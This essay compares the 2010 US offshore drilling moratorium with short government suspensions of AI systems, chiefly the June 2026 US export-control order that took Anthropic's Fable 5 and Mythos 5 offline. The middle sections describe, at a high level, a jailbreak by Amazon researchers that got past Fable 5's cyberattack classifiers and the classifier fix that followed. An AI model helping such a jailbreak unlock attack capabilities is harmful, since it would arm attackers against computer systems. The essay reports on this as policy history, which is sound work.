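The American ban was unusually strict while it lasted. Governments with large offshore industries and no spill of their own did not attempt anything like it. Two of Salazar's three reasons for the second ban did not apply in the North Sea, where neither country had a leaking well or a clean-up fleet already in use. The comparison therefore does not establish that oil interests dictated both policies.

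### How far to trust the pattern

The prediction fits the cases fairly well, but there are only a handful of them, and they are far from independent. Most concern the same coasts under the same federal law, and the December 2010 decision overlapped with the 2006 ban. Choosing a theory after seeing the outcomes can also make it look more accurate than it is.

A more serious problem is that industry opposition and legal limits nearly always predict the same outcome, so these cases can't show which of them kept the bans on work under way short. The American bans of this kind suspended existing leases, and the law treats such suspensions as temporary. The long closures were refusals to sell new leases. Hagerty left the 2010 suspensions out of a report on drilling moratoria because the legal consequences of the two "can differ widely".

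Some closures may also last because few companies want to drill in the closed areas. Even in the open part of the Gulf, MarineLink reported that companies bid on only about 0.4% of the area offered in August 2026. A 2022 sale in Alaska's Cook Inlet attracted one bid. Low demand does not explain the closure of the eastern Gulf, where the industry has lobbied for access for years, but it could partly explain why there has been little pressure to open the Atlantic.

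### Six explanations for October 2010

The cases still help in weighing the competing explanations for the early end. The table lists evidence that would distinguish each explanation from the others.

| Explanation | What would set it apart | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and regional pressure | Concessions when pressure was high but the safety work was unfinished, or private requests that changed the date | No major concession between July and September; no such requests are known |
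| The courts | A lifting soon after a defeat, or as part of a settlement | Salazar answered his defeat with a second ban; another challenge was pending in October |
| The election | A rush to finish before polling day | Bromwich reported a month early, but after his public forums had ended |
| The sealed well | A ban that lasted while oil flowed and ended soon afterwards | Salazar lifted it 89 days after BP capped the well and 23 days after officials declared it dead |
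| New safety rules | A lifting tied to the rules, which officials then enforced | He lifted it 12 days after announcing the rules, and the regulator held back most permits |
| A temporary design | An end date and exit conditions in the original order | Both bans had an end date, and the July memorandum set conditions |

Environmental groups blamed industry pressure for the early end, but the history of the eastern Gulf makes that explanation hard to accept without qualification. The day after the announcement, Rowell wrote that the administration had "buckled" and quoted Kieran Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity, who called the decision "a display of the oil industry's power over the White House". The American Petroleum Institute also opposed closures in the eastern Gulf off Florida, where it has failed under presidents of both parties. If pressure worked in October 2010, it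 was probably more because thousands of people in Louisiana had wages at stake than because the industry had a strong lobby.

The institute's president, Jack Gerard, said that lifting the ban would "only be symbolic" unless permits followed quickly, and they did not. An administration that had given in to the oil companies would presumably have issued the permits they needed. Salazar instead lifted the ban without quickly issuing permits, as an administration would if it wanted credit for ending the ban without taking much risk. The permit delay is therefore stronger evidence against industry pressure than against an electoral motive.

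Feldman's injunction probably affected how Salazar justified the second ban more than when he ended it. The Santa Barbara rulings suggest that Salazar's lawyers would have had good reason to want an end date even if no one had sued in 2010. Companies had paid for their leases, and judges had already refused to let the department suspend such leases indefinitely.

It is difficult to tell whether the sealed well or the new rules did more to end the ban early, because Salazar had asked for progress on both safety and spill response. Capping the well was not enough by itself, and Hickel's decision in 1969 shows that a government does not always wait for a leak to stop. The rules were announced closer to the lifting of the ban, and they were the last large item on Salazar's list that officials could finish by themselves. Peter Lehner of the Natural Resources Defense Council objected that ending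 the ban was "premature" because nobody yet knew what had caused the disaster. Salazar had made the same point in July, so he settled for less than he might have, and politics may have played some part.

The moratorium's temporary design explains more than any other factor. It explains why drilling became legal again in 2010 at all, but not why the ban ended on 12 October, since it could have stayed in place until 30 November as planned.

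Salazar may have chosen six months because he expected the industry to fight a longer ban. If so, the industry influenced the policy before it sent any letters. The drafting gives this idea little support, because officials kept the six-month limit while making the rest of the ban stricter. But the limit may have come from an earlier discussion that was never made public.

On this evidence, the ban ended in 2010 mainly because Salazar had written it to expire that year. He lifted it in October mainly because the well had been sealed and the new rules were ready, though political pressure may have brought the end forward by days or weeks. The private advice Obama received could still change that judgement, but US law lets a former president keep such advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office, in Obama's case until January 2029.

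## Short suspensions of AI systems compared with the drilling ban

The US order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 had no end date, unlike the drilling bans, yet it lasted only 18 days. Since 2023, regulators in Europe and Asia have also suspended AI systems for periods of 12 to 72 days. Most of these suspensions applied to one company's product, whereas the drilling ban applied to an industry.

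### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5, the version for general use, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that could help a cyberattack.

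Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past some of these safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about it almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

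On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models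 stayed available.

### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter briefly explained his fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, and that the wording became public through the press.

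In public, officials talked mainly about the jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

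Anthropic disputed this account that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

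Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in its tests. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had by then signed an open letter supporting its position, which makes it harder to dismiss.

Officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, which Nolan (2026) lists among the reported reasons in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos*. This concern fits Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials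 suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Fear about who was using the models explains why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, which a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain by itself, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get past.

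Hostility may have played a part too. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. There was much less reason to suspect hostility in 2010, because the officials who stopped drilling had just announced plans to expand it.

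The fullest official explanation came after the order ended. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

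### How the suspension ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that a deal was in preparation.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on it (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

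Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. Officials could check a list of American organisations but not the general public, so the order of release is consistent with a fear of foreign access. It also let people defending important computer systems use Mythos 5 again.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His public statement, which appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, and said the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Reuters saw his letter to the company, and DW listed the three commitments in it:

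- to look for security risks and deal with them before others raised them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity

The letter also let the department restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quoted it. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter included no criteria for doing so and no promise of a hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, had sued over the order on behalf of a customer, so it had reason to stress those gaps.

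Anthropic described its side of the bargain in more detail. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming and pass them to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, help from its engineers in testing them, and computing power for research.

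It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
4. how easily someone could find out about it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first. Officials who thought the finding had unlocked a cyber weapon would presumably have scored it high. The two sides had not agreed on such a measure in June, so they could not have written a clear test for ending the suspension even if Lutnick had wanted one.

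Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not fully return, although Lutnick had also removed its licence requirement. Anthropic restored it to the American organisations approved on 26 June and said it was still coordinating with the government about other partners, including foreign ones. Drilling also did not resume as soon as the moratorium ended in 2010, although the main obstacle then was a formal permit requirement.

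### A fix, a bargain or a retreat

Lutnick narrowed the order after 14 days and withdrew it after 18. This sequence fits the common reading of the drilling ban better than the ban's actual history does, because Salazar never reopened part of the Gulf before the rest. It is less clear whether outside pressure caused Lutnick's retreat.

The administration was under pressure to restore access. Besides the open letter from security experts, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what criteria he would use to restore access. The members wanted an answer by 26 June. Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5 that day, though the timing may be a coincidence. A customer had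 sued on 23 June, and allied governments had lost a tool they used to defend their networks. Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

Anthropic was under pressure too, and probably more of it. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed paperwork to list its shares. Bove argued that the risk of the government switching off its models at will could hinder the listing. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to settle, and it could negotiate over its own products. An oil company in 2010 could not end the moratorium by making Salazar an offer, because the moratorium applied to every company.

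The result looks like a bargain. Lutnick lifted the order only after the company had changed its safeguards and promised cooperation on future models. It is hard to say how much safer this made people. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, blocking the technique in Fable 5 removed very little risk. If the technique was a serious danger, as officials claimed, then they accepted a fix within 18 days, and the public had to rely mostly on the company's account of how well it worked. The government's clearest gain was earlier access to later models, which it could have sought without a suspension, though perhaps with less success.

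### Three earlier kinds of suspension

Italy's data protection authority announced the first prominent national suspension of an AI chatbot on 31 March 2023. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. A fault that month had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The regulator also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and objected that the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

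The authority published a list of demands on 11 April, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The authority had given OpenAI until the end of September to install a proper age-verification system, so it was relying partly on a promise when it lifted the suspension. Salazar had similarly accepted the oil industry's promise to build a containment system.

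South Korea's suspension of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was milder. On 15 February 2025, DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores at the suggestion of the country's privacy regulator, which was examining how it handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and made other corrections.

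Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Both acted because people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after the company had introduced further safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its promises, and reserved the right to block Grok again.

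| | Drilling bans, 2010 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fatal blowout and continuing oil leak | Jailbreak report and fear of foreign misuse | Data leak and privacy concerns | Privacy concerns | Sexualised images of real people |
| Legal power | Offshore drilling law | Export controls | EU data protection law | Data protection law; the company agreed to suspend | National laws on online content |
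| Scope | New deepwater drilling by every company | Two models; foreigners by law, everyone in practice | The whole service in Italy | New app downloads | The chatbot in each country |
| Who lost money | Rig crews, suppliers, vessel owners and oil companies | Anthropic and business customers | OpenAI and some paying users | DeepSeek, probably little | xAI, probably little |
| Court challenge | Injunction after 25 days, then a second ban | Customer's lawsuit, dropped without a ruling | None known during the suspension | None known | None known |
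| Exit condition | End date; safety conditions added in July | None set at first; three commitments at the end | Published list of demands | Corrections to data handling | Safeguards against such images |
| Length | 137 days, including the gap | 18 days, with part of Mythos 5 back after 14 | 28 days | 72 days | 22 and 12 days |

The longest AI suspension, DeepSeek's, was also the mildest. Existing users lost nothing, so few people had a reason to demand a quick end. This fits the theory of organised interests, but the regulator may simply have needed ten weeks to finish its investigation.

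Italy provides the best example of a suspension with clear conditions for ending it. OpenAI knew within two weeks what it had to do, and it restored the service 17 days later. Anthropic had to work out in private talks what would satisfy Lutnick. Lutnick still lifted his order sooner than Italy did, so published conditions do not seem necessary for a short suspension. They do let outsiders check whether the company met them.

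### Why the 2010 court route was mostly closed

Judge Feldman blocked the first drilling ban under the Administrative Procedure Act's arbitrary-and-capricious test, but Congress exempted export controls from that test. Title 50 of the U.S. Code provides that functions exercised under the export-control law "shall not be subject to" the Act's sections on public consultation and judicial review. A company harmed by Lutnick's order therefore could not bring the claim that worked for Hornbeck.

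It could still argue that Lutnick had acted *ultra vires* (outside his legal powers), but that is much harder to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to bar it from receiving American exports because of forced labour. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the company had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the law. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the meaning of a statute would not be enough. The judges repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and added that courts owe the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

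Most of Feldman's objections to Salazar's moratorium would fail this test, because they concerned poor reasoning, and the export-control law does not let a judge strike down an order for that alone. Lutnick's letter had similar faults. It cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

Critics of the order also made a more basic objection, that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Between 2009 and 2014 the department had issued three opinions that remote access to software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls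 to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, found the legal basis plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and he thought that might cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions that enable a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review essay replied that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. It suggested that the government might instead point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. The essay questioned this argument too, because the rules do not treat sharing ordinary compiled software with foreigners as a release of technology, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct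 the original code from it.

The critics seem to have had the stronger argument, but they might still have lost in court. Much of their case relied on the department's own regulations and past opinions, and the judges in *Changji Esquel* doubted that breaking a regulation could make an action ultra vires. The textile company had also pointed to a pending bill that would have given the department explicit power to do what it had done, but the court said a bill Congress had not enacted could not create a clear prohibition.

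Two other arguments might have had a better chance. First, the members of Congress read a section of the export-control law as requiring the department to consult other agencies and the public before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed that no other agency had done a review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter. A judge who disagreed might have found in that section the "clear and mandatory" rule needed to meet the test. The second argument was that the order restricted speech. Courts have treated published computer code as protected by the First Amendment, and they generally still hear constitutional claims when Congress has limited other kinds of review.

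No judge ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case in July after the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Even if the court had moved as fast as it did in the Hornbeck case, it would not have ruled until 8 July, eight days after Lutnick lifted the order.

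As in 2010, the company with the most at stake left the lawsuit to others. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so it was not generally afraid to sue the government. It may have thought that talks would be quicker, or that a lawsuit would harm the talks.

The lack of ordinary review had its greatest effect on what the public learned. The injunction pushed Salazar to explain himself in his July memorandum, but Lutnick never had to write one. If a future export order lasts for months, the affected company will have time to sue but may still be unable to force the department to explain the order.

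### Where the parallel holds

Both governments used a blunt measure. Salazar stopped 33 wells because another one had blown out, and Lutnick cut off every foreigner because some might work for hostile intelligence services. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone, much as uncertainty about a second drilling ban kept rigs idle after the injunction.

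The 2026 order, however, had the opposite fault in its choice of companies. Feldman asked why Salazar had punished the whole industry for one company's accident, whereas the question in 2026 was why Lutnick had singled out one company if its rivals' models could do the same things. A government that wants to act quickly may find it hard to avoid both complaints, because testing each rig or model takes time.

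Both measures were also expensive from the first day. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and some businesses had built products on it. Spencer Fane noted that an 18-day suspension fell between the short outages that service contracts usually cover and the long ones that might justify cancelling a contract. Small businesses in Louisiana had similarly gone without compensation.

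In both debates, people feared that customers would leave for good. In 2010 they worried about rigs going overseas. AI customers can leave much faster, and return as quickly, since switching to another model may take hours instead of weeks. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order signaled to foreign customers that they should not build their future on American AI. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that restrictions of this kind would leave the United States behind. These were predictions, like the job forecasts of 2010, and 18 days was probably too short to test them.

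### Where the parallel breaks down

The largest difference is that Salazar was responding to a fatal blowout, while Lutnick acted before any disaster, on a warning about what someone might do. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

In 2010 everyone could see when BP had capped the well, and Salazar could count clean-up ships. A possible cyberattack has no such end point, so officials have to decide how much remaining risk to accept before ending an AI suspension. Most Americans backed the drilling ban in June 2010, after weeks of news about the leak, but a jailbreak demonstration that the public never saw is unlikely to win similar support.

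The AI suspension also had no equivalent of Louisiana, whose politicians pressed for months to end the drilling ban. Anthropic's customers lived all over the world and still had access to its older models. Three of the four House members who wrote to Lutnick were from California, where Anthropic is based, but they asked for evidence and criteria without demanding that he lift the order. The suspension ended long before anyone could have organised a campaign like the one in the Gulf.

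The theory of organised interests still applies to Anthropic itself, because a single company with a great deal to lose does not need to persuade others to share the cost of lobbying. But Anthropic's rivals stood to gain customers while its models were offline, whereas in 2010 nearly all the deepwater companies were losing money. The rivals' gain was limited because the government was also slowing their releases. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

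The companies also differed in their attitude to regulation. The oil industry wanted to drill again as soon as possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the order that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found too dangerous. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked for government help to slow AI development.

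The AI industry may therefore not fight every restriction, but people often support a rule in general and resist it when it applies to them. Amodei wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and he spent the weekend after the order trying to get it reversed. Anthropic said the government should act through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its conduct in June shows how a company reacts when officials stop only its product, at short notice. That conduct is weaker evidence of how it would react to a slowdown that applied to all its competitors too.

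### One product or a whole industry

None of the AI suspensions stopped an industry. Even the American order applied only to Anthropic, which could still train new models and sell its older ones. The closest equivalent in 2010 would have been an order to stop one company's rigs, or the rig-by-rig suspensions that Feldman suggested.

The drilling ban left existing production running, so drivers hardly noticed it at the petrol station. The Fable 5 order instead switched off a finished product that people were using and let development continue. An AI measure designed like the drilling ban would temporarily stop all developers from training or releasing more powerful models, but leave today's models in service.

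Such a halt would probably meet a different kind of resistance. Users would lose nothing at first, so fewer customers would be angry. Developers would still have to pay for staff and computers they could not fully use, much as oil companies in 2010 kept paying rent for idle rigs. No American company would lose customers to an American rival that was free to carry on, which would remove one of the strongest reasons to want a quick end. Foreign competitors might still gain, and opponents of the halt would probably press that argument harder over time. The 18 days of June 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how long an industry-wide halt would last.

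These suspensions are better evidence of how governments may deal with single products. No second order like Lutnick's seems to have become public by early December 2026, and the other suspensions described here had all ended by the time he issued his. But the department does not normally publish such letters, and officials may not need to send one if a developer delays a release at their request. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how he could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".
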